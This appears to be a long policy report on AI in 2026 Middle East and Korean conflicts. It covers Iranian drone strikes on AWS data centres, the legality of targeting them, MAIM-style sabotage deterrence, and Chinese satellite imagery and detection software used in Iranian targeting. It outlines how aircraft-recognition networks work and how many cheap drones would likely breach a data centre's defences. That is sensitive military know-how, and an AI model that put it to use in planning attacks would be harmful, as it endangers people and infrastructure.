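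The Arab Reform Initiative thinks Iran's main use of AI in the war was to fabricate victories. Pro-Iranian accounts spread satellite images of American bases with AI-generated fire and wreckage added. The German magazine Der Spiegel had to withdraw pictures after forensic analysis showed that AI had made them. Although such fakes are easy to produce and take analysts a long time to disprove, they provide no defense against air attack.

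### Is this an AI race?

There is little sign that Iran and Israel expanded their AI programmes in response to each other. Before the war, Iran's leaders had set a goal of joining the world's top ten countries in AI, but they had plenty of reasons besides Israel to want their own AI, starting with sanctions. Israel developed its best-known targeting tools mainly for use against Palestinians and Hezbollah. Neither country was close to training a frontier model, and Israel relied on foreign cloud companies. The 2026 attacks on computing sites came during a war that had already begun for other reasons, and no public evidence suggests that either side meant to stop the other from training a model.

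There is still a serious case that AI widened Israel's lead. Israel's air force could already reach most of Iran, especially after it damaged Iranian air defences in 2024 and 2025. Such an air force can run out of known targets before it runs out of bombs, as Israel's did in earlier wars in Gaza, so software that finds more targets makes the same aircraft more useful. The software also helps planners track moving people and launchers, and Israel killed many senior Iranians in both wars.

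AI's contribution is difficult to separate from Israel's other advantages. Israeli agents smuggled drones into Iran before the June 2025 attack, and the United States contributed aircraft, missiles and intelligence in 2026. Israel would have held a large military advantage in both wars without AI. AI probably increased that advantage, but no one has published a comparison that would show by how much, such as the time needed to find a launcher with and without the software.

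Iran could respond without matching Israel's technology. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while some of the missiles fired at it cost millions. Iran had also spread authority among local commanders so they could keep fighting if an attack killed their leaders. In the 2026 war, Iranian missiles killed 26 people in Israel and injured more than 4,000. Iranian missiles and drones also damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American bases across the region.

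The closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record and gave Iran something to bargain with after it had lost most of the air war. To close the strait, Iran needed only to frighten shipping companies and their insurers, which it could do with mines, small boats and a few missiles.

An article in Small Wars Journal goes further and interprets the closure of the strait, together with strikes on Qatar's gas plants, as an attack on the AI industry. Qatar produces about 38 per cent of the world's liquid helium, which chip factories need. But the article offers no evidence that Iran considered helium, and the effect on oil and gas prices was reason enough to close the strait.

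These two views of the war are compatible. AI probably helped Israel and the United States destroy more of what they could find, and Iran suffered far more damage than it caused. But finding targets faster did not make Iran surrender or make tankers safe. The chip embargo helped keep Iran far behind in AI, but it had little effect on the mines, missiles and simple drones Iran used to threaten the strait.

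## Attacks on data centres in Iran and the Gulf in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iran also used its simple drones to hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power on a huge scale. Over the next five months Iran attacked AWS again in Bahrain, and strikes on Tehran wrecked two computing sites.

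MAIM depends partly on the threat of attacks like these. Before 2026 there was little evidence of how much damage they would do to a large cloud company, or how the owners would respond. The attacks in the Gulf now provide some evidence, although there is no sign that either side was aiming at a frontier model.

### From the first drones to the July missiles

| Date in 2026 | Site | Attack | Result |
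|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS sites in the UAE | Iranian Shahed drones | Fire, structural damage and flooding |
| 1–2 March | AWS site in Bahrain | Iranian drone that came down nearby | Partial outage |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah computing centre, Tehran | Missile, probably American or Israeli | Building reportedly destroyed |
| 1 April | AWS site in Bahrain | Iranian drone | Extent of damage unclear |
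| 2 April | Oracle site in Dubai | Iranian claim only | The UAE denied any hit |
| 6 April | Sharif University computing centre, Tehran | Air strike, probably Israeli | Servers and research data lost |
| 21 July | AWS site in Bahrain | Cruise missiles, according to Iran | Extensive damage, no visible effect on services |

Press reports get several of these dates wrong. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the first strikes before sunrise. But 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes an AWS log saying that "objects" struck one site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. The problems in Bahrain began just before 9 a.m. local time on 2 March, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log from Alkira, a networking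 company that uses AWS.

The same log records that a second part of the Bahrain operation failed on 23 March, but *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates that failure to April. The log's date is probably right because Alkira recorded the failure as it happened, but the log does not include a cause.

According to Georgia Tech, the Financial Times reported a drone strike on Amazon Web Services in Bahrain on 1 April. The next day, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had destroyed Amazon's centre there, almost certainly referring to the same attack. Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* reports that Iranian state media also claimed a hit on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that the UAE government rejected this claim.

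*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent, also reports an attack on Bahrain on 30 April, but there probably was no attack that day. A ceasefire was in effect, and 30 April was the day AWS posted an update on repairs to damage that Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) traces to early March.

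CNN also reported that the United States had responded to Iran's attacks by striking an Iranian data centre, but did not name it or give a date. One candidate is a building on Haghani Street in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a state bank. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported its destruction on 11 March, and The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre. The other is the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology, where, according to an open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026), a "direct US-Israeli airstrike" destroyed servers and research data on 6 April.

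The Bank Sepah strike fits CNN's description better. It came ten days after the first attack on Amazon, and Geopolitical Monitor attributes it to the United States and Israel together. The letter blames both countries for the Sharif strike without saying whose aircraft dropped the bomb, but Israel publicly justified attacks on Iranian universities. It therefore makes sense to treat these as separate strikes and to regard Sharif as less likely to be the American one, although neither government has settled the question.

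### The reasons each side gave

Iran's explanation changed over time. Its Fars news agency first said that the attack in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). It is unclear how setting fire to servers would have shown what they were used for.

In April the Revolutionary Guard described its strike as retaliation against "espionage" firms for the assassination of Iranians (China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)). In July it said it was retaliating for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), though another Iranian statement again cited Amazon's services to American military intelligence.

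Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract for the Pentagon's cloud computing, and the Maven targeting system runs on AWS. But no public evidence connects Maven or any other military software to the buildings Iran hit. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. AI software that must respond quickly is a more plausible use for a Gulf data centre, because sending data to the United States and back takes time.

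RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew what the data centres were running. It thinks Iran may have wanted to disrupt daily life and any military work it happened to hit, and to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. American technology companies were especially attractive targets because the American stock market depends so heavily on them. Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) suggests that Iran may also have been punishing the UAE for its ties to Washington.

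The July attack is the best evidence for a political motive. By then AWS's Bahrain operation had been out of action for months and most customers had left, so the missiles were unlikely to have interrupted military computing there. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported no effect on Amazon's services. Iran may have wanted to prevent repairs, but the site's link to a well-known American company was probably reason enough to attack it.

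Israel said it attacked Iranian universities because they did military work. The European Union first imposed sanctions on Sharif in 2012 over its links to Iran's nuclear programme. Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishy, called the computing centre civilian infrastructure and said strikes had hit more than thirty academic institutions in five weeks. Both statements could be accurate, because a university can do military research in one building and store student records in another. Neither side has published evidence of what the destroyed servers were used for. Sharif was also helping to build Iran's national AI platform, but Tajrishy's letter does not list the platform among the losses.

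The purpose of the strike on Bank Sepah is easier to guess, because the bank pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post reported that the missile hit while the bank was processing salaries, a day after an apparent cyberattack disrupted its services. Iranian media described the site as an administrative building. A military spokesman called the strike illegitimate and threatened to retaliate against banks linked to America and Israel (ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026)).

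### When a data centre is a lawful target

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the first strikes, applies a two-part test. A data centre is a military objective if its present or planned use makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

A data centre is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the armed forces, so Amazon's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough by itself. A building that runs targeting software would easily qualify, while one that only stores park rangers' personnel files would not. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a centre supporting the Pentagon's cloud contract is targetable, but this doesn't establish which centres support it.

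An attacker must judge whether a site is a military target before striking it, and must presume that the site is civilian if in doubt. Iran first said that it struck the AWS sites to find out what they were used for, which implies that it did not know. That explanation comes close to admitting that it broke this rule. If no armed force was using the sites or about to use them, the attacks were unlawful. Even an attacker acting in good faith may struggle to follow the rule, because cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs and can move it from one country to another. RUSI therefore doubts that an enemy can reliably tell a military data centre from a civilian one.

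If one of the sites did run some American military software, the whole building would become a military objective, even if banks and food-delivery companies used most of it. The expected harm to civilians must still not be excessive compared with the military gain, but lawyers disagree about what to include in that comparison. The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of such a building, which would make an Iranian attack easier to justify. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and would expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as hacking the military's servers.

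The same test applies in Tehran. Military research elsewhere on Sharif's campus would not make the university's computing centre a lawful target. Bank Sepah is a harder case because it pays soldiers, which helps the war effort but does not contribute directly to the fighting. The United States has long argued that such economic targets can be lawful, but many other governments disagree.

A peacetime attack on a frontier training project would be even harder to justify. The United Nations Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is not an armed attack. Even in wartime, destroying the project would have to offer more than a speculative advantage. Fear of a rival's future superintelligence would rarely meet that standard unless the rival already had definite military plans for the model. A government that thought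 its survival was at stake might ignore the law, but it would have trouble persuading other countries that the strike was legitimate.

### Six months of failed repairs

AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power supply. A customer who keeps copies of data in two zones should be safe from a fire in one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this protection failed because the March strikes put two of the three UAE zones out of action at about the same time. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region.

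Much of the damage was indirect. Firefighters cut the power, and the water used on the fires ruined more equipment. One site lost 14 racks of servers, a tiny part of a large data centre, but flooding and cooling failures spread the disruption much further, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. In Bahrain, a drone caused damage by landing near a data centre.

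In early March, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. On 30 April it said recovery would take several months, and that week it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 6 May the database company MongoDB told its users that it had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)).

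On 15 September AWS acknowledged that some of the loss was permanent. In the UAE it was "unable to restore access" to data held only in one of the three zones, though it was still working on the other two and replacing damaged equipment (StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*). In Bahrain it could not restore data stored only in that region, because the damage covered several zones. Markovic reported that AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said most customers in both countries had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach.

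Amazon can easily afford its losses from the strikes. It waived its March charges in the region at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to a news report reposted on macaw.me. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts AWS's revenue at $169 billion a year, so the waiver cost about eight hours of revenue. Rebuilding will add to the cost, but local businesses that had kept no copies of their data abroad probably suffered more.

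The outage shows a risk for governments that want to keep their data and AI services on national soil. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the conflict area, which a bank or ministry can do only if the law lets it store data abroad. RUSI points out that Ukraine kept its public services running under Russian attack partly by using foreign data centres. A regional power that insists on a purely national cloud gains some protection from foreign suppliers, but makes its own data centres more valuable targets for its neighbour.

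### Insurance and Gulf investment

Insuring data centres in the region has become more expensive and sometimes impossible, CNN reported. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said some insurers would not take on certain risks and some clients were reconsidering projects. Another insurance executive, Philip Wray, said owners could do little to protect such buildings from bombs and drones. The UAE is considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

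Gulf governments have a lot to lose. They had pledged more than $2 trillion in investments with the United States, and the UAE is building Stargate, which would be the largest AI data centre outside America. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran tried to frighten investors away from such projects and failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy, proximity to customers in India and East Africa, and state funds that can wait decades for a return. The investment company Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

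Soliman is probably right that the Gulf states will keep building. They have spent most of a decade trying to rely less on oil and gas, and AI is increasingly central to that effort. He also cites Taiwan, which built its chip industry under decades of Chinese threats. It is less clear that American companies will keep building in the Gulf. They answer to shareholders, and Soliman acknowledges that most of them had kept quiet about their plans. He was writing in May, before the July attack and before AWS disclosed that some data was permanently lost. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the AWS sites were still offline. It may take years to see whether companies put their next large projects elsewhere.

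Soliman's figures on air defence are less reassuring than he suggests. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 got through, so defenders stopped about 95 per cent. Soliman concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But if each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 at one site has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one hit. Those 20 drones might cost about a million dollars, while Soliman puts the price of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $30–50 billion. A single drone would not destroy a site of that size, but it could do serious harm. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that knocking out some of the exposed cooling units can be enough to shut a data centre down.

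Soliman's argument also depends on Iran's aim. If Iran mainly wanted to scare off investors, it has had limited success so far, but if it wanted to disrupt daily life and punish Gulf rulers for hosting American forces, it succeeded for at least a few weeks.

### Was this deterrence by sabotage?

The attacks in the Gulf match only part of the pattern that MAIM describes. Under MAIM, a state would notice a dangerous AI project, warn its owner to stop, and if necessary damage the project enough to delay it. The owner and others like it would then hold back from such projects.

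Iran did not identify a dangerous AI project. AWS's Gulf regions sell storage and general computing, and nobody has shown that a developer was training a frontier model in them. Stargate would have been a more obvious target for a government worried about frontier AI, but it is not among the sites Iran is known to have hit. The targets in Tehran were not dangerous AI projects either. A bank's payment system is not an AI project, and Sharif's national platform was far behind the frontier.

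There was no public warning before 1 March. On 11 March, after the strike on Bank Sepah, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of possible technology targets in the Gulf and Israel, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. CNN counted 29 targets, including sites of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, while DW reported up to 30. On 31 March Iran threatened a dozen or more American companies by name, and it hit Bahrain the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

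Iran made these later threats to deter American and Israeli attacks, not to restrain AI. It threatened to punish technology companies if the attacks continued. The Revolutionary Guard's own account implies that the threats failed, because it described the strike in Bahrain as a response to further assassinations.

The damage is the closest parallel to a strike on AI training. A few drones put large data centres out of action for more than six months, far longer than AWS first expected. A strike might delay a training run for less time, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can store them on another continent. But they would still have to find tens of thousands of suitable chips to continue. An AWS partner told Haranas that computing capacity was scarce, so a developer without spare chips could lose months.

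No AI developer is known to have slowed its work because of the strikes. Amazon still plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, including two projects in Louisiana worth $18 billion. If the danger in the Gulf discourages companies, they will probably build somewhere safer instead of building less. That would hurt the Gulf states without making anyone's models less capable. The United States and China cannot so easily move their data centres out of each other's reach, so the threat of sabotage might work differently between them.

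These events may show that AI sabotage has become cheap enough for regional powers. Iran has few advanced chips and no frontier programme, yet it caused lasting damage to one of the richest companies in the world. A deal between Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's data centres would not bind a third country with drones and a motive to attack. Any data centre in the Gulf where American companies train frontier models will be within range of Iranian attack.

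The other reading is that a war already under way is weak evidence of how deterrence would work in peacetime. The United States and Israel had killed Iran's supreme leader and were bombing the country every day, so Iran had little to lose by hitting Amazon as well. In peacetime the drones would be just as cheap, but Iran would have far more to lose from the likely American response. Iran had been able to reach the Gulf's data centres for years and is not known to have physically attacked any of them before the war. American threats may have deterred it, or it may have had no reason to attack.

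The first reading is right that large data centres are physically fragile and that a regional power can disable one. The second is more convincing on whether a state would attack a data centre to stop a rival from training a model, and whether the rival would then give up. MAIM requires a government willing to risk war over a rival's training run, but Iran began attacking data centres only when it was already at war.

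## Chinese and Russian help for Iran, and what patrons can withhold

Iran needed only coordinates to attack a data centre, because it stays in one place. Aircraft and missile batteries move, and pictures from Iran's own military satellites were too coarse to locate them. During the 2026 war Iran appears to have obtained much sharper pictures from Chinese companies, as well as intelligence from Russia. Israel relied on American companies for cloud computing and AI models. A supplier can stop a service far more easily than it can take back a weapon, so patrons that supply services ought to have some control over how their clients fight.

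### How MizarVision labelled American bases

MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, makes AI software that looks for military equipment in satellite pictures. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* puts the company's staff at fewer than 200 and dates its first large batch of pictures to 20 February 2026, eight days before the war. A week later the company showed eleven American F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda, an Israeli air base. It also identified seven E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, according to FlightGlobal.

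MizarVision has not published its method, but the standard technique is well known. Developers collect thousands of overhead pictures in which people have drawn a box around each aircraft and entered its type. They train a neural network on these pictures until its boxes and types mostly match theirs. To search a new picture, the software cuts it into tiles and gives each likely object a box, a type and a confidence score. It then drops objects with low scores, merges duplicates and converts each position into latitude and longitude. Comparing counts from different days shows which aircraft have arrived or left. MizarVision also uses the signals that aircraft and ships broadcast to identify themselves.

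The quality of the picture matters more than the software. An F-22 is 19 metres long, so at half a metre per pixel it spans 38 pixels, enough to tell it from other fighters. At five metres per pixel, the estimated resolution of Iran's Noor-3 satellite, it spans about four, too few for any program to identify it reliably. With a sharp picture, a trained analyst could count eleven fighters in a few minutes without AI. The software is more useful for checking dozens of bases every day or searching a large area of sea for an aircraft carrier.

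MizarVision probably got its pictures from several suppliers. A representative told the South China Morning Post that the company used both Western and Chinese suppliers, and called its work normal business. Hu Bo, who analyses satellite imagery at Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that the pictures of American forces came from American and European satellites.

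John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, agreed with Hu that the satellites were not Chinese, and blamed the European company Airbus. His committee had simulated the orbits of four Airbus satellites and found two daily periods, each about ten hours long, in which at least one could have photographed Prince Sultan. Ten hours is most of the daylight in a February day, so the test ruled out very little. Moolenaar also argued that Chinese satellites could not take such detailed pictures, but two days later the Financial Times described a Chinese-built satellite that could. Airbus said Moolenaar's letter contained many inaccuracies.

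### Did the labels help Iran?

MizarVision posted its pictures on social media, where Iran could see them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using them to improve its targeting, according to the trade publication Army Recognition. But American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether such products were a real threat, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In April, The Wall Street Journal could not establish whether Iran was using Chinese imagery to guide its operations, according to an article republished by To Vima.

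Moolenaar's case rests on an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base on 27 March, which wounded at least twelve Americans, damaged at least five refuelling planes and destroyed an E-3 radar plane. MizarVision had labelled both types of aircraft there a month earlier and kept publishing pictures of the base. The posts may have helped Iran, but it could probably have planned the attack without them, because radar and refuelling planes are obvious targets and Iran seems to have had newer pictures of its own.

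Western suppliers responded by restricting access to their satellite images. The American company Planet Labs first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Shakil (2026) reported that on 4 April the company said it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all imagery companies to do so. Vantor, another American supplier, said it did not sell to Chinese entities and limited requests for images of places where American and allied forces were operating.

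The American request did not apply to Chinese companies. Bill Greer, co-founder of the non-profit satellite service Common Space, complained that Iran was still getting its data while the public was losing access. A Dubai reseller with a Chinese partner advertised images free of "export license delays". The request removed one source of images, but there is little evidence that Iran ran short of them.

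### A satellite bought in orbit

The evidence that Iran controlled a Chinese-built satellite is much stronger. The Financial Times obtained leaked Iranian military documents and compared them with satellite images and orbital data. *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), The Irish Times' republication of the investigation, reports that the Revolutionary Guard agreed in September 2024 to pay about 250 million yuan ($36.6 million) for TEE-01B. The Chinese company Earth Eye had launched the satellite that June and handed it over in space, a form of sale it calls "in-orbit delivery".

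The TEE-01B satellite can pick out details about half a metre across. Its logs show that it photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March, and President Trump confirmed on the 14th that Iran had hit planes there. It also photographed bases in Jordan, Kuwait and Djibouti, a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates and an aluminium smelter in Bahrain. Some of the pictures were taken before attacks and others after, so Iran could use them to choose targets and check the damage.

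The contract also let Iran use ground stations owned by Emposat, a Beijing company, to send the satellite instructions and receive its pictures. Israel and the United States had struck Iran's own stations in 2025 and 2026. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, pointed out that the two countries could not simply bomb a Chinese station in another country. The arrangement protected Iran's access to the satellite from its enemies but left Iran dependent on Emposat.

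China's foreign ministry called the Financial Times report untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. The Maritime Executive (2026) judged that the newspaper had done its own research rather than passing on a leak from an intelligence agency with a motive. On 8 May, in *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), the US State Department said that Earth Eye had supplied images to Iran and that Chang Guang, which runs China's largest constellation of imaging satellites, had photographed American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. It accused MizarVision only of publishing images, but imposed sanctions on all three companies.

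### Jordan, Hormuz and Russian intelligence

In July an Iranian missile attack killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Two months later, American officials said that Iran had obtained high-resolution satellite images from Chinese sources before the attack (Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026)). Iran also obtained images afterwards, according to i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026). The officials did not name the supplier or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. *US attempts to blame China for Jordan base attack* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, emphasised this. Beijing denied playing any part.

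According to a further report, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026), Chinese data improved Iran's ability to track ships through the Strait of Hormuz. One satellite could not do this, because a ship can cross the strait between its passes. Chang Guang has more than 150 satellites and, according to Chinese state media, can photograph the same place up to 40 times a day. If the report is right, Iran was probably receiving a regular service from a company like Chang Guang.

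Russia's help came from the state. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, confirmed that Russia was aiding Iran, according to the Middle East Institute. Ukraine said Russian satellites had photographed the British-American base on Diego Garcia, Al Udeid in Qatar and Saudi oil and gas fields, all of which Iran later attacked. Russian intelligence also reportedly gave Iran a list of 55 energy sites in Israel. But Russia has its own reasons to photograph American bases, and power stations are easy to find on a map. It is "not entirely clear" how much imagery Russia passed on, according to The Space Review.

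The table ranks these claims from best to worst supported.

| Claim | Main source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Iran used TEE-01B to photograph American bases | Leaked documents checked against orbital data | Strong, though China denies it |
| Russia gave Iran military intelligence | General Caine | Strong on the fact, weak on the amount |
| Earth Eye and Chang Guang supplied images during the war | US State Department | Moderate; no published proof |
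| Iran had Chinese images before the Jordan attack | Unnamed American officials | Moderate; supplier not named |
| Russia photographed particular sites for Iran | Ukrainian government | Weak to moderate; Ukraine is at war with Russia |
| Chinese data improved ship tracking at Hormuz | A press report | Weak |
| MizarVision's labels guided Iranian attacks | Second-hand account of an intelligence assessment | Weak |

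The claims about pictures and intelligence are the best supported, and the claim that depends most on AI is the least. Iran's choice of targets doesn't settle whether it had outside help. The Hudson Institute observes that by March Iran was firing less but aiming more selectively, at targets such as radars and refuelling aircraft, and infers that it had help. But a country running short of missiles would also save them for the most valuable targets.

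### American cloud services for Israel

Israel's main AI suppliers are private American companies. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry, from data centres in Israel. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids both companies from suspending service, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of use. Israel evidently foresaw that employees or activists might press the companies to withdraw. The contract would not stop the US government from ordering them to withdraw.

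The Israeli armed forces also use commercial AI models. The Associated Press found in February 2025 that their use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was almost 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Soldiers used the tools to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which they could compare with the output of Israel's own targeting systems. A translation error could therefore affect a strike even though the commercial model never proposed a target.

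In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some storage and AI services for the unit in September but kept its other contracts with Israel, including those for cybersecurity.

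The withdrawal seems to have had little military effect. Unit 8200 reportedly moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the loss did no operational damage. Microsoft enforced its own rules but did not change how Israel collected intelligence, because another supplier was available and the unit had several weeks' warning.

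### What a supplier can switch off

A supplier can apply pressure most quickly by cutting off live data. If Emposat stopped relaying TEE-01B's pictures, Iran would still own the satellite but might have no way to use it, and its existing pictures of parked aircraft would soon be out of date. A supplier can also end cloud access within hours, although a customer with copies of its data can start again elsewhere. Much the same is true of subscriptions to commercial AI models.

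A supplier has much less control over weapons it has already delivered. The Chinese missiles that Pakistan already holds would still work if Beijing halted deliveries, although Pakistan's fighters would need spare parts in a long war. A downloaded AI model keeps running, though it falls behind as better ones appear. A patron also cannot take back training, including whatever Russian specialists have taught North Korea.

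AI-assisted targeting needs both recognition software and a continuing supply of recent, sharp images. Iran could train its own program to recognise aircraft, or adapt a free one, and nobody could then take it away. A patron that wanted to limit such targeting would therefore do better to control the images than the software.

Using this leverage also tends to weaken it. A client that has lost a service, or watched another country lose one, has reason to find a second supplier, store its data at home or write protections into its contracts, as Israel did with Nimbus. Patrons may therefore save their leverage for a serious crisis, but by then the client may have prepared for the loss.

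### Have patrons used it?

The clearest recent case of a patron withholding data comes from outside the regional rivalries. In March 2025 the United States paused arms deliveries to Ukraine, stopped sharing intelligence with it, and suspended its access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Within a week Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored the intelligence and the images. This is good evidence that withholding data can change a client's position quickly, although nobody can tell how much the data mattered, because arms deliveries were paused too. Ukraine also had no other supplier that could replace American intelligence in a few days.

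Pressure on Israel has worked less well. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of 3,500 bombs to discourage an assault on Rafah. Israel attacked anyway, though American officials said the operation was more limited than they had feared. Trump got Israel to stop exchanging strikes with Iran in June 2026, but no public report connects this to a threat to withhold data or software.

No public evidence shows that China has cut off images to restrain Iran, though it probably could. A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official approval. If Washington could persuade its imagery companies to withhold pictures, Beijing could presumably do the same with its own, but it may not want to. Dennis Wilder, who used to lead the CIA's analysis of China, said Beijing has long supplied Iran with weapons partly to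 gain influence over it on other matters, and that influence would shrink if China stopped supplying them.

So far, no patron has publicly used AI technology to make one of these regional rivals change course. The Ukrainian case suggests that a determined patron could do so by withholding data, but only if the client had no other patron to turn to. Iran had both China and Russia.

### Help through private companies

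A government can help a client through private companies and deny responsibility. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Post that the Chinese state can disclaim what nominally private firms do, even when they act at its direction. MizarVision holds a certificate required of suppliers to the Chinese armed forces, and a veteran of the state space programme founded Emposat. But such official connections are common in China's space industry and do not show that anyone in Beijing ordered these firms to help Iran.

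A supplier may also not know what its customer is doing. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, and it acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists had described the archive. If the leaked Earth Eye contract is genuine, a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guard signed it, so the company can less easily claim ignorance.

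Denials did not stop Washington from blaming Chinese companies, but they may have confined the dispute to them. The State Department punished three firms, not the Chinese government, and the two presidents still held their September summit. The penalties seem to have changed little. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* predicted that they would have no practical effect. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that weeks later Chang Guang published detailed pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters, which it called "routine satellite news".

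Russia relied less on private companies than China did, and does not seem to have faced heavier penalties for it. In June, a month after the United States had put the Chinese firms on its sanctions list, the Middle East Institute was still urging Congress to have the administration sanction the Russians who had shared intelligence with Iran. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, so Washington had fewer penalties left to threaten.

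## North and South Korea: sanctions, alliance and automated response

North Korea is poorer than Iran and under tighter sanctions, but it has nuclear weapons and, since 2024, a mutual-defence treaty with Russia. South Korea is one of the world's main chip producers and is therefore far ahead of the North in AI, but it has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise to defend it. This combination is dangerous because the South wants to detect and destroy nuclear missiles before launch, and North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command.

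On 21 September 2026 a mine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarised Zone, the strip of land between the two armies. South Korea blamed the North, which denied responsibility. In October North Korea told its border troops to take "prompt and resolute action" if South Korean forces threatened them, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea tells border troops to take ‘resolute action’* (2026). North Korean soldiers crossed the border about 40 times in October and November, according to a South Korean lawmaker cited in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026).

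### AI drones in state media and outside evidence

Most public information about North Korea's military AI comes from its own state media. They reported that leader Kim Jong Un ordered mass production of suicide drones in November 2024, watched tests of AI-equipped versions in March 2025, and called AI a top priority in modernising weapons that September. A year later he toured arms factories and asked for more AI and automation, according to Reddy's *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (2026). AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reported that he visited a drone exhibition on the east coast on 29 October 2026 and said that putting high-level AI into unmanned weapons should come first.

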